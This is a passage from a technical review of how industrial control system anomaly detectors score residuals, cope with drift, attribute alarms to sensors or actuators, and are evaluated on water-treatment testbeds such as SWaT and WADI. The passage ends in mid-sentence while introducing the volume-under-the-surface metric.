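The third step smooths the score with a moving average, because the error often jumps briefly during normal operation. The fourth compares the smoothed score with the threshold, which is the highest smoothed score in the validation data. For example, suppose the average covers four time steps and the threshold is 5. If the three scores before the 11 were 1, 1 and 2, the average is 3.75 and there is no alarm. If the next score is also 11, the average rises to 6.25 and the alarm comes ten seconds late. A single spike of 11 between low scores would not reach the threshold.

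A threshold at the highest validation score produces no false alarms on the validation data, but one odd, harmless time step can raise it so much that the detector misses real attacks. Bommireddy and colleagues use the 99th percentile of the validation scores, which is less sensitive to a single odd step but flags 1% of normal operation even if the plant's behavior doesn't change.

### Variables that hardly change

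The interquartile range excludes the outer half of the residuals, so scaling by it can produce very large errors for actuators that seldom move. If a valve switches during 2% of normal operation and the model predicts it almost perfectly the rest of the time, the median and interquartile range of its residuals might both be 0.001. A residual of 0.5 when the valve switches then becomes a scaled error of 499.

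The effect depends on whether the validation data contain such a switch. If they do, the threshold may end up in the hundreds, and the flow sensor's score of 11 is then too low to raise an alarm. If they don't, every later switch may raise a false alarm. For a variable that never changes, the range can be zero, which leaves the score undefined.

A common remedy is to add a small constant to the range. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (*Where Does Detection Fail?*, 2026) add 0.01 in their version of GDN's rule, which lowers the valve's score from 499 to 45 but the flow sensor's only from 11 to about 9. Garg and colleagues instead scale each variable to run from 0 to 1 in the training data and clip later values to between −4 and 5. They keep the 14 SWaT pump signals that are constant in training, since an attack may change them.

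The size of the constant matters. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWaT detector that divided six actuators' unchanging readings by a spread of $10^{-8}$, which made any later change enormous. Some of the plant's water quality sensors had also shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the recordings. Together these problems limited the detector to a precision of 0.16 and an F1 of 0.27.

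### How much the scoring rule matters

Garg and colleagues tested the scoring rule separately from the model. They combined ten models with four rules on seven datasets, including SWaT and WADI, and ranked the rules from 1 (best) to 4:

| Rule | How it judges an error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Subtracts the average training error, then combines the variables | 3.3 |
| Fixed Gaussian | Compares it with the mean and spread of the training errors | 3.2 |
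| Moving Gaussian | Compares it with the mean and spread of recent errors | 2.0 |
| Smoothed moving Gaussian | As above, then smooths each variable's score over time | 1.5 |

The Gaussian rules convert each error $E_{i,t}$ into a measure of how improbable such a large error would be, and add these up over the variables:

$$a_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{E_{i,t}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

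Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors. An error three standard deviations above the mean has a tail probability of 0.00135, which adds 2.9 to the score if the logarithm is base 10. Because the rule sums the scores across variables, moderate errors in several variables can raise an alarm when GDN's maximum would not.

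Garg and colleagues used a composite F-score, the harmonic mean of precision per time step and the share of attacks detected at least once. On SWaT, one autoencoder design scored from about 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on the rule for raising alarms. With the smoothed moving rule, nine of the ten models scored between about 0.4 and 0.6, so changing the rule mattered more than changing the model.

One of the ten models involved no learning and predicted zero for every reading, so its error was the scaled reading itself. With the moving Gaussian rule, it scored 0.38 on SWaT and 0.41 on WADI. OmniAnomaly, a neural network with its own fixed scoring rule, scored 0.15 on SWaT and 0.24 on WADI.

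The moving rules do better because they adapt when the normal level of error changes. They can also adapt to an attack, but Garg and colleagues' SWaT data barely tested for this. Their rule looks back over 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours, and because they had cut the ten-hour attack to 550 seconds, no remaining attack was long enough to shift the average much. They also chose the smoothing width using results on the test data, which favours the top-ranked rule.

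### Five detectors on three plants

Shi and colleagues studied what happens to residuals when normal operation changes, using stored residuals from five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, a testbed that combines simulated power generation with a boiler, a turbine and water treatment. The detectors are GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD, NSIBF and GeCo. NSIBF combines a neural model of the plant with Bayesian filtering, and GeCo derives process models automatically from normal data.

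To compare them, Shi and colleagues scored all the residuals with one formula, which they call covariance-normalised residual energy:

$$e_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathbf{r}_t-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0)^{\top}\,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_0^{-1}\,(\mathbf{r}_t-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0)$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}_t$ holds the signed residuals at time $t$. The mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ and covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_0$ of the residuals on normal training data form the reference for normal operation. The energy is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, given the cloud's shape.

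The covariance lets the score account for correlations between residuals. Suppose the residuals for a valve and a flow sensor each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both residuals are 1, the energy is 0.53. If one is 1 and the other is −1, the residuals are just as large, but the energy is 10. GDN's rule scores each variable separately, so it would give both cases the same score.

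When the reference fits, the energy of $p$ residuals averages $p/2$. Shi and colleagues divided each recording into one-hour blocks, took the median energy in each block, and divided the median of these block medians by $p/2$. This ratio can be calculated without attack labels, and a value near 1 means that the reference still describes typical operation.

They also set an alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the training energies, which should flag about 1% of normal steps. On SWaT, four of the five detectors flagged nearly 80%:

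| Detector | Typical energy relative to $p/2$ | Normal steps flagged | Attack steps flagged | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 8,710 | 79.6% | 93.3% | 0.814 |
| FuSAGNet | 72.6 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 0.848 |
| TranAD | 2,150 | 78.3% | 93.4% | 0.428 |
| NSIBF | 62.5 | 80.3% | 94.1% | 0.836 |
| GeCo | 0.18 | 1.3% | 68.8% | 0.887 |

The high recall in the first four rows is of little use because only about one in seven flagged steps belongs to an attack. But the ROC-AUC values show that GDN, FuSAGNet and NSIBF still rank most attack steps above most normal ones. Their scores have risen during both normal operation and attacks, so the old threshold is far too low.

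Some of the flagged steps are probably real disturbances, since SWaT's slow recoveries are labeled as normal. Residuals also tend to be larger on new data than on training data, but that can't be the main explanation, because the typical energy of all five detectors stayed at or below about 1 on HAI. GDN's normal energy on SWaT rises during the recording, which looks more like drift. *CANDI* (2026), a paper on adapting detectors to such shifts, reports a statistical test for a stable long-run level. The test gives a p-value of 0.83 for SWaT, which is no evidence of such a level.

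Shi and colleagues did not identify the physical cause. GeCo's 1.3% comes from the same plant over the same days, so the change in the plant alone cannot explain the false alarms. They also depend on how strongly a detector's residuals respond to that change.

WADI's figures are even more extreme. The typical energy was between 21 million and 78 million times $p/2$ for GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD, but only 1.94 times $p/2$ for NSIBF and 0.005 times $p/2$ for GeCo. GDN's normal energy on WADI rose in a sudden step. A ratio in the millions could come from a residual that barely varied in training and then moved to a new level, and one WADI sensor was recalibrated between the two recordings. A gradual change in the water is hard to reconcile with a ratio that large.

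These results seem to contradict GDN's published precision of 99% on SWaT, which implies only about four minutes of false alarms. The discrepancy may arise partly because Shi and colleagues used a different scoring formula and a lower threshold. The median and range in GDN's rule may also contribute. Deng and Hooi do not specify which recording they used to calculate these statistics, but they prefer them to the mean and standard deviation because they are "more robust against anomalies". That advantage matters mainly if the recording contains attacks. If they used the whole attack recording, a lasting rise in the errors would largely cancel out. A detector running in a plant could not calculate the statistics this way, because it would need errors from future days.

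### Updating the picture of normal

The obvious response to drift is to keep re-estimating what is normal. Shi and colleagues left the detectors alone and recalculated the mean and covariance of the residuals every hour, using a 12-hour window that ended one hour earlier. They also tried a guarded version, which skips an update if more than 20% of the previous hour's steps exceeded a high threshold. After 24 skipped updates in a row, it allows the next one anyway. These are the ROC-AUC values:

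| Detector | SWaT, fixed | SWaT, hourly | SWaT, guarded | WADI, fixed | WADI, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.802 | 0.450 | 0.785 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.709 | 0.920 | 0.458 | 0.774 |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.583 | 0.787 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 | 0.886 | 0.823 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.675 | 0.578 |

On WADI, guarded updates raised the ROC-AUC of GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD by 0.20 to 0.34. With the fixed reference, GDN and FuSAGNet had ranked attacks slightly worse than chance because the step in energy during normal operation was larger than the effect of the attacks. The size of the gains is uncertain because the test recording is only two days long. The 95% interval for GDN's gain runs from 0.07 to 0.56, and the interval for TranAD's gain just includes zero.

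Updating the references made NSIBF and GeCo worse on WADI, where their original references still fitted. A 12-hour window contains far less normal operation than the training recording, and it may include attacks.

On SWaT, the update could make the ten-hour attack look normal. A simpler method that Shi and colleagues also tested shows how. It keeps the reference fixed and scores each step by the share of energies in the same 12-hour window that are no higher than its own. Suppose an attack raises the energy above every normal value. In the first hour, the window contains no attack steps, so the attack ranks at the top. By the end of the tenth hour, nine of the window's twelve hours are attack hours. A typical attack step then exceeds the three normal hours and half of the nine attack hours, or 62.5% of the window, so a threshold at the 99th percentile would no longer flag it.

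This percentile method lowered ROC-AUC on SWaT by 0.19 to 0.22 for GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD. On WADI, which has no such long attack, it achieved 80 to 91% of the gain that guarded updates gave the same three detectors.

The guard raised FuSAGNet's score on SWaT from 0.709 to 0.920, above the fixed reference, and recovered most of GDN's loss. TranAD and GeCo scored the same with and without it, so the guard probably seldom stopped an update that mattered. It can only react to an attack that raises enough alarms.

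Plain hourly updates do improve GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF on SWaT, by 0.13 to 0.33, when the ten-hour attack is left out of the scores but kept in the windows. The drift correction therefore works on SWaT as well, but this one attack outweighs its benefit in the overall score. Plant operators cannot leave such an attack out, because ten hours of tampering may look the same from the residuals alone as ten hours of a new operating routine.

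Moving only the threshold is a smaller intervention. Shi and colleagues kept the old reference and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the last 12-hour window. These are the results on SWaT next to those of the guarded reference, which also has a moving threshold:

| Detector | Moving threshold only: attack steps flagged | Normal steps flagged | Guarded reference: attack steps flagged | Normal steps flagged |
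|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 16.4% | 10.4% | 35.1% | 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 19.5% | 2.0% | 71.2% | 1.4% |
| TranAD | 1.0% | 2.2% | 7.1% | 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 71.1% | 3.3% | 40.2% | 4.7% |
| GeCo | 16.2% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 1.2% |

NSIBF needed only a new threshold, while GDN and FuSAGNet did much better with a new reference. GeCo had no drift problem, and both changes took away most of the 68.8% recall it had with the original threshold. Most of these combinations control false alarms, but several do so by missing nearly all of the attack time.

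Shi and colleagues therefore propose updating the reference only where the typical energy is more than 10 times $p/2$ and keeping it where the energy is less than 3 times $p/2$. None of the 15 pairs of detector and testbed fell between these thresholds. This policy gave a mean ROC-AUC of 0.809, compared with 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with every pair updated. Updating would have reduced accuracy for all eight pairs that the policy left unchanged. Of the seven it updated, four improved clearly, and the other three, all on SWaT, stayed level or got slightly worse.

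The rule has not yet been shown to work in live use. It is applied to each recording as a whole, after the fact, and a long attack also raises the typical energy. Shi and colleagues chose the limits of 3 and 10 by looking at GDN on the same three testbeds, although the policy did about as well on the other 12 pairs. The rule selected 17 recordings of short batches from a distillation plant, and only 5 of them improved.

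### Better prediction without better detection

Drift also makes the model's own predictions worse, so another option is to retrain the model on new data as they arrive, but this again risks teaching it from attacks. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, tested what would happen without that risk. They let an autoencoder keep learning during the test but used the labels to exclude every attack step from its updates, which no operator could do. They ran 180 combinations of nine datasets, four training settings and five random starts.

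Reconstruction error on the normal steps used for the updates fell in all 180 cases. Detection, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, clearly improved in only 90 cases and got worse in 75. SWaT was among the datasets that benefited, improving in every run and by an average of 12.2 percentage points. On Daphnet, a set of recordings from wearable sensors, detection fell by an average of 8.8 points. Mao and colleagues did not test WADI.

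Training lowers the error on normal data, but detection depends on whether attacks score higher than normal steps. Suppose an unusual but normal step has an error of 0.8 and an attack step has an error of 1.0. If an update lowers these errors to 0.5 and 0.4, the model predicts normal operation better, but the attack now scores lower than the normal step. Training doesn't prevent this because the loss includes no attack steps.

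Without labels, the detector has to estimate which steps are normal. Mao and colleagues' main practical version learned only from steps that scored below the 95th percentile of the validation scores. It clearly improved detection in 27 of the 180 cases. In another 63, only the version with labels clearly improved it. One likely weakness of the practical version is that drift pushes normal steps above the 95th-percentile threshold, which excludes some of the steps most useful for learning.

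Shi and colleagues found a related effect when they added a small trainable layer to GDN and trained it on normal HAI data. The mean squared error on normal data fell by 27.3%. Whether detection improved depended on the reference they used to score the new residuals:

| | Average precision | Attack steps found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original GDN | 0.573 | 67.1% |
| Extra layer, reference recalculated | 0.452 | 50.4% |
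| Extra layer, original reference kept | 0.593 | 72.1% |

Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall. Recalculating the reference after the residuals changed made detection worse. This may be because the more closely a model fits the training recording, the more abnormal any later departure from that recording appears. For example, if better training halves the standard deviation of a residual from 0.10 to 0.05, a later drift of 0.20 grows from two standard deviations to four, and its contribution to the energy quadruples. Normal energy rose sharply in two of HAI's five test recordings, which is consistent with this explanation, but Shi and colleagues did not separate it from other possible causes.

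On SWaT, the same change reduced the normal error by 15.6% but lowered ROC-AUC from 0.764 to 0.664. When Shi and colleagues instead took the reference from normal steps in the test recording, which again requires labels, the original model scored 0.907 and the changed model 0.904. The outdated reference therefore caused most of the drop, and the changed model could still separate attacks from normal operation almost as well as the original.

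### From a rate to a day's work

A threshold set on normal data may not keep its false-positive rate on new data. For GDN on HAI, Shi and colleagues set thresholds at the 99.5th percentile of normal data not used to fit the model's weights, so 0.5% of normal steps should have exceeded them. With a rule like GDN's own, the false-positive rate on the test data was 0.51%, and the detector flagged 38.4% of the attack steps. With the energy score, the false-positive rate was 2.19%, and the detector flagged 72.1% of the attack steps.

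The energy score ranks attack steps above normal ones more reliably than GDN's rule does. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detects 67.1% of the attack steps, while GDN's rule detects 43.3%. But an operator who installed it expecting a false-positive rate of 0.5% would get more than four times as many false alarms as planned.

These rates look small until they are applied to a whole day. If all 8,640 steps in a day are normal, the rates above and two of those measured on SWaT amount to:

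| False-positive rate | Flagged steps a day | Total flagged time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (intended on HAI) | 43 | 7 minutes |
| 1.3% (GeCo on SWaT) | 112 | 19 minutes |
| 2.19% (energy score on HAI) | 189 | 32 minutes |
| 79.6% (GDN on SWaT) | 6,877 | 19 hours |

Consecutive flagged steps form a single alarm for someone to answer. The 189 steps would therefore make one half-hour alarm if they were all consecutive, but 189 alarms, or one every seven and a half minutes, if they were all isolated. The number of alarms is the number of flagged steps divided by the average length of an unbroken run, so with four steps to a run, 189 flagged steps would make about 47 alarms. A moving average tends to produce such runs, because one large spike stays in a four-step average for four steps. The false-positive rate does not measure run length, so a plant cannot use it alone to predict how often its staff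 would be interrupted.

Precision, the share of flagged steps that belong to an attack, also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a plant has one ten-minute attack a month, which is 60 steps out of 259,200. At the rates measured on HAI, the energy score would flag about 43 of those 60 steps and about 5,700 normal ones, for a precision below 1%. GDN's rule would flag 23 attack steps and about 1,300 normal ones, for a precision below 2%. About 12% of the steps in SWaT's test recording belong to attacks, so the same detector would have far higher precision there.

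## Finding which sensor or actuator is affected

The residuals behind an anomaly score can show where in the plant to look, which the score alone does not. The simplest diagnosis is to sort the variables by scaled residual and inspect those with the largest values.

Given the attack times, Garg and colleagues ranked the variables by residual during each attack and counted a success if the top three included at least one true cause. Their best model succeeded on 63% of the attacks in SWaT and 54% in WADI. For an attack with a single cause, three random picks would include it about 6% of the time on SWaT and 2% on WADI, so the residuals clearly help.

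The true rates may be slightly higher. The published percentages fit fractions of 35 SWaT events and 14 WADI events, but only 33 and 12 of those events have usable cause labels. If the unlabelled events were counted as failures, the rates for the labelled events alone would be 67% on SWaT and 63% on WADI. Garg and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to attacks whose effects spread to other variables, which then rank above the original cause.

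### GDN's WADI case

Deng and Hooi use GDN's graph to trace the affected variable back to the cause. In their example, a WADI attack on a stage 1 flow sensor, the valve that controls the flow had the highest score even though it was working, because GDN had predicted that it would open and it did not.

Deng and Hooi then looked at the attention weights, which set how much each neighbour contributes to a prediction. They marked the valve's neighbours with weights above 0.1, which included the flow sensor. A plot of the predicted and observed valve status showed how the two variables disagreed.

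This narrows the search, but it does not show that the flow sensor caused the error. The same disagreement would appear if the flow were real and the valve's status signal were stuck. Deng and Hooi knew the source of the error from WADI's attack documentation. An operator would need a third measurement, such as the tank level, which should rise if water is flowing in. The neighbours' weights add up to 1, so as many as nine of them could exceed 0.1. A healthy sensor can also have a high weight simply because it is useful for prediction.

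Deng and Hooi describe one of WADI's 15 attacks and give no results for the others, so the case shows that the method can work but not how often. Measuring a success rate requires a fixed definition of success and a count of all attempts. Even if they had picked the attack at random, one success in one attempt would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

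### What attribution methods calculate

A residual shows where a prediction failed. Attribution methods instead estimate how much each input contributed to the score. The most direct way is to replace one variable's readings with normal ones and recalculate. If $f(W)$ is the anomaly score of a window $W$, the contribution of variable $j$ is

$$\phi_j = f(W) - f(W \text{ with normal readings for } j)$$

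Suppose the anomaly score in the WADI case is 11. If replacing the flow sensor's readings with normal ones lowers the score to 1, the flow sensor's contribution is 10, even though the valve has the largest residual. If replacing the pH sensor's readings lowers the score only to 10.9, the pH sensor's contribution is 0.1.

Other methods also estimate how much each input affects the anomaly score. A saliency map multiplies each input by the rate at which the score changes with that input. SHAP replaces variables in many combinations and averages each one's effect on the score. LEMNA, designed for security software, alters the input many times and fits a simpler model to the results.

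### A test on 156 manipulations

Earlier tests of diagnosis were small. Kravchik and Shabtai located eight of ten SWaT attacks correctly by looking at the few variables with the largest errors. Fung, Zeng and Bauer ran a much larger test in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024), with five detectors and eight attribution methods. They used 43 manipulations of single variables from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. They counted an attack on several variables as several manipulations.

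They first ranked the variables by their residuals at the time of the alarm. Two of the detectors, AR and PASAD, model each variable separately. The other three are neural networks that forecast all variables from the last 50 time steps: a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM).

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Right variable ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | Average position, as a share of the list |
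|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 38% |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 30% |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 19% |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 14% |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 17% |

On a list of SWaT's 51 variables, an average position of 19% is about tenth place. On WADI's 123, it is about 23rd.

The percentages cover only the manipulations that each detector found. The CNN ranked the right variable first in 40 cases, which is 39% of its detections but only 26% of all 156 manipulations. More than half of its detections came from the simulated chemical plant, so these percentages are not success rates for water systems.

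Fung and colleagues suggest that AR and PASAD do badly because they ignore relationships between variables, but Garg and colleagues' best model for diagnosis also handled each variable separately. The poor results may therefore be specific to these two detectors, or may come from ranking the variables at the moment of the alarm.

The attribution methods did not improve on ranking variables by the neural networks' residuals. At the moment of the alarm, the three best placed the right variable 19 to 26% of the way down the list on average, compared with 14 to 19% for the residual ranking.

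### The effect of timing

Much of the difficulty comes from the timing of the alarm. In SWaT's attack on the water quality sensor AIT504, the false reading shut down the reverse osmosis process. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger the GRU detector. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, once the plant had responded and many other variables had departed from their predicted values. By then there was plenty of evidence of a problem, but little of it pointed to AIT504.

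An early alarm causes the opposite problem. Of the 103 manipulations the CNN detected, it detected 52 within the first 50 seconds, when part of its 50-step input still came from normal operation. It detected another 41 after 100 seconds or more, and only 10 in between.

Fung and colleagues therefore also calculated the attributions from a window that began exactly when the manipulation began. With LEMNA, this moved the manipulated sensor or actuator from an average of 25% of the way down the ranked list to 11% for the CNN, and from 24% to 8% for the GRU. An operator could not do this during an attack because its start time is unknown. Fung and colleagues suggest trying different start times on the historian's data afterwards.

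LEMNA worked about as well on manipulations that the detector missed as on those it detected. With the CNN, LEMNA ranked the manipulated sensor or actuator at an average position of 11% in both cases, whereas the average position from residual ranking worsened from 16% for detected manipulations to 33% for missed ones. Attribution could therefore help engineers who know from another source, such as an overflowing tank, roughly when something went wrong.

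Small changes were harder to attribute than large ones, and on/off actuators were the hardest devices to identify. Even with the correct start time, LEMNA ranked manipulated sensors about 8% of the way down the list, but on/off actuators 25 to 29% of the way down. Fung and colleagues think this is because the methods treat the states of a pump or valve as points on a continuous scale. The difficulty with actuators matters for SWaT because 19 of its 43 manipulations affected them.

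No single method was best throughout, so they combined three of them. After putting the results on a common scale, they added them up:

$$s_j = s_j^{\text{residual}} + \beta\left(s_j^{\text{saliency}} + s_j^{\text{LEMNA}}\right)$$

The weight $\beta$ is 1 for sensors and 2.5 for actuators, where residual ranking is weaker. The combination ranked the right variable higher than any single method did at most of the times tested, and it did best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. $\beta$ was chosen on the same manipulations used to test it, so the gain may be smaller in another plant.

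### How accurate a diagnosis has to be

Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate hypothetical diagnoses from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten variables that omitted the right one 5% of the time scored 4.3. The score fell to 2.9 when the list omitted it 20% of the time, roughly the combined method's rate on SWaT, and to 1.6 at 40%, close to the rate for residual ranking. A list of all 34 variables in the example, which always included the right one, scored only 2.4.

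Seven people are too few for precise conclusions, but they clearly preferred a longer list that rarely omits the cause over a short one that often omits it. Some also complained that false alarms sent them on "wild goose chases" and that alarms gave too little context. In a later study, *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners and found that they often struggled with tasks beyond detection, including diagnosis.

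### Comparing with similar normal operation

Replacing a variable's readings to see how the anomaly score changes can mislead if the substitute values don't fit the other readings. For example, if a pump is running and the substitute flow comes from a time when it was off, the new window combines a running pump with no flow. This combination is itself abnormal, so the change in the score no longer measures the original reading's contribution.

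Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, avoid this by taking substitutes from similar moments. For each variable, their method finds the three normal windows in which the other variables most resemble the current ones, and averages the effect of using their readings:

$$\hat{\phi}_j = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left[f(W) - f\left(W \text{ with } j \text{ from normal window } k\right)\right]$$

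To make the search faster and less sensitive to noise, they compare compressed versions of the windows, for example from a variational autoencoder. These are the average shares of the true causes that each method placed in its top three and top ten on SWaT:

| Method | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, a standard form of SHAP | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| AERCA, which learns causal links | 29.0% | 45.5% |
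| ShaTS, a relative of SHAP for time series | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Similar windows, autoencoder version | 53.7% | 69.4% |

Ranking the 51 variables at random would give 5.9% and 19.6%, so KernelSHAP did no better than chance. The new method did clearly better, but its top ten still missed 31% of the true causes. Mishra and colleagues average over anomalous windows instead of attacks, so SWaT's ten-hour attack may strongly affect these figures. The figures are also not comparable with the 63% reported by Garg and colleagues, who count an attack as a success if any one of its causes is in the top three.

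An easier goal is to find the affected part of the plant. *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) reports that the predicted causes included at least one attacked subsystem in 8 of 11 SWaT cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for this rate runs from 39% to 94%. The result is also less useful if each prediction lists many subsystems, since a list of all of them would always count as correct.

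### A contextual digital twin

A digital twin is usually a detailed simulation of a plant. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) replaces the simulation with rules learned from normal data. For each window of 30 readings, its system, SCDT, describes each sensor with 13 numbers, including the minimum, maximum and slope. It groups normal windows by actuator states and then by similarity, and stores the usual range of each number for every group. SCDT can therefore treat a rising tank level as normal when the inlet valve is open and abnormal when it is closed.

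A language model, GPT-5-mini, turns these ranges into short descriptions of normal behaviour. When SCDT finds an anomaly, the same model compares the current window with the descriptions for the relevant actuators and writes a diagnosis. SCDT chooses the relevant actuators by measuring how much the sensor's normal behaviour differs between each actuator's states. Woo and colleagues give the language model this processed evidence instead of the raw readings to guard against invented explanations. The language model also decides whether the window is anomalous if the rules give no clear answer.

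One example is the SWaT attack in which the inlet valve MV101 stayed open and the first tank overflowed. SCDT flagged the level sensor's behaviour as inconsistent with the states of MV101 and the outlet pump P101, and recommended checking both. This shortlist is useful, but only MV101 was attacked, according to the attack log.

SCDT's F1 scores of 0.89 on SWaT and 0.58 on WADI measure only detection. Woo and colleagues give an example of a good diagnosis but report no success rate, so, as with GDN's WADI case, we can't tell how often the system produces one.

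### Attacks, faults and ordinary changes

Correctly identifying the affected device does not show what caused the anomaly. A detector calculates its score from the readings alone, so if a failed sensor and an attack produce the same readings, they get the same score and the same attribution. Training data from normal operation also contains no examples from which the model could learn to distinguish a worn pump from an attack, or either from an operator's decision to run the plant in a new way.

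Three patterns show the problem:

| Readings | Possible attack | Possible fault | Possible ordinary cause | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through a closed valve | False flow reading | Failed sensor or leaking valve | Sensor calibration | Second flow meter, tank level, maintenance record |
| Pump running with unusually low flow | False flow reading | Worn pump or blocked pipe | Operator partly closed a valve | Pump's power use, inspection, operator's log |
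| Inlet valve open while the tank is full | Valve held open | Stuck valve | Operator opened it by hand | Controller's commands, operator's log |

A model trained on labelled examples of each cause could learn to tell some of these causes apart, which engineers call fault isolation. Fung and colleagues consider this impractical for large plants because it needs examples of many kinds of attack on many devices.

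SWaT and WADI cannot supply examples of faults, because their labels cover only attacks. Deng and Hooi mention "system faults and attacks" as targets for detection, but their tests on these recordings measure only attack detection. Some attacks look like faults, such as a valve that fails to open, but they start and stop on a schedule, whereas a real fault such as pump wear may develop over months.

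Two other recordings contain faults, but neither can be used to test whether a detector can distinguish a fault from an attack. DAMADICS contains faults that engineers induced in three actuators at a Polish sugar factory. Garg and colleagues' best model placed a true cause in its top three for 96% of these events, far more often than on SWaT or WADI. SKAB, from a small water circulation system, includes partly closed valves and an unbalanced shaft. On SKAB, random scores achieved a composite F-score of 0.54 for detection, almost as high as the 0.56 achieved by Garg and colleagues' best overall detector.

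Mishra and colleagues also applied their method to an operating blast furnace with more than 100 sensors and compared its results with past anomalies that experts had diagnosed. The experts found that the identified causes agreed well with known process failures. This test is closer to the faults of a working plant, but it provides little evidence about water systems or attacks.

Operators need more than the anomaly score to tell the possible causes apart. The people Fung and colleagues surveyed said they would combine attributions with control system logs, follow-up tests and written troubleshooting procedures. For the open inlet valve, operators would first check whether the controller had commanded it to open. If it had, they would next check the level reading or operator action behind the command. If it had not, the valve may be stuck or someone may have interfered with it, and an inspection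 could reveal a mechanical fault. Evidence of a deliberate attack would have to come from other records, such as logins and changes to the controller's program.

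## How detection accuracy is measured

Point-wise F1 is calculated over time steps, so long attacks affect it more than short ones. In SWaT, one attack of about ten hours supplies nearly two thirds of the attack steps. Inoue and colleagues' detector had a point-wise F1 of 0.80 on SWaT even though it flagged nothing in 23 of the 36 attacks. Other measures count attacks, give more credit for early alarms or allow for imprecise timing, and a detector that does well on one may do badly on another.

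### Counting attacks instead of time steps

Attack-segment recall is the share of attack segments in which the detector flags at least one time step. Nijsse and colleagues count 35 segments on SWaT and 14 on WADI. Suppose one detector finds only SWaT's ten-hour attack and another finds only the other 34, with no false alarms from either. The first has a higher point-wise F1, but its segment recall is 3%, while the second's is 97%.

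The measures can diverge widely. Suppose a recording of 1,000 steps contains one attack of 100 steps and four attacks of 5 steps each. Detector A flags the whole long attack and nothing else. Detector B flags only the last three steps of each attack.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Point-wise F1 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Attack-segment recall | 20% | 100% |
| Range-based recall | 0.20 | 0.74 |
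| Average delay for detected attacks | 0 steps | 21 steps |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Most operators would prefer B, which detects all five attacks, although it detects the long one very late. Segment recall does not measure this delay. It also does not count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every step would score 100%. Researchers therefore have to report it with a measure of false alarms. Garg and colleagues do this with their composite F-score, which combines segment recall with point-wise precision.

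### Range-based scores and detection delay

Range-based recall, which Tatbul and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives each attack a score for being found at all and another for how much of it the detector flagged. In its simplest form, for $M$ attacks,

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\alpha\,\varepsilon_i + (1-\alpha)\,o_i\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is 1 if the detector flags any part of attack $i$ and 0 otherwise, $o_i$ is the share of the attack it flags, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. With $\alpha = 0.5$, detector B gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.515 for the long attack and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 for each short one, for an average of 0.74.

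Range-based precision takes the share of each alarm, or unbroken run of flagged steps, that lies inside an attack and averages these shares over all alarms. A ten-second false alarm therefore lowers precision as much as one that lasts all day. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* points out that the method also assumes the detector raises at least one alarm.

In the full version of range-based F1, researchers can also give extra weight to the early part of an attack, or reduce the credit when several alarms cover the same attack. Two range-based F1 scores are comparable only if all their settings match. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detectors, found few papers that used this measure.

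Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm during it. The average normally includes only detected attacks, which is why detector A has a delay of zero despite missing four attacks out of five. A detector that raised a permanent alarm would also have zero delay. On SWaT, part of the delay may come from the labels, since some attacks took effect only after their labels began.

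### Volume under the surface

ROC-AUC needs no threshold, but it treats an alarm one step after an attack the same as an alarm in the middle of a quiet night. Volume under the surface (VUS) softens the edges of the labels. Each attack gets a buffer on both sides, in which the label falls gradually from 1 to 0, so that high scores close to an attack count as partly correct. The calculation is repeated for every buffer width $\ell$ from 0 to a maximum $L$, and VUS is the average area under the curve:

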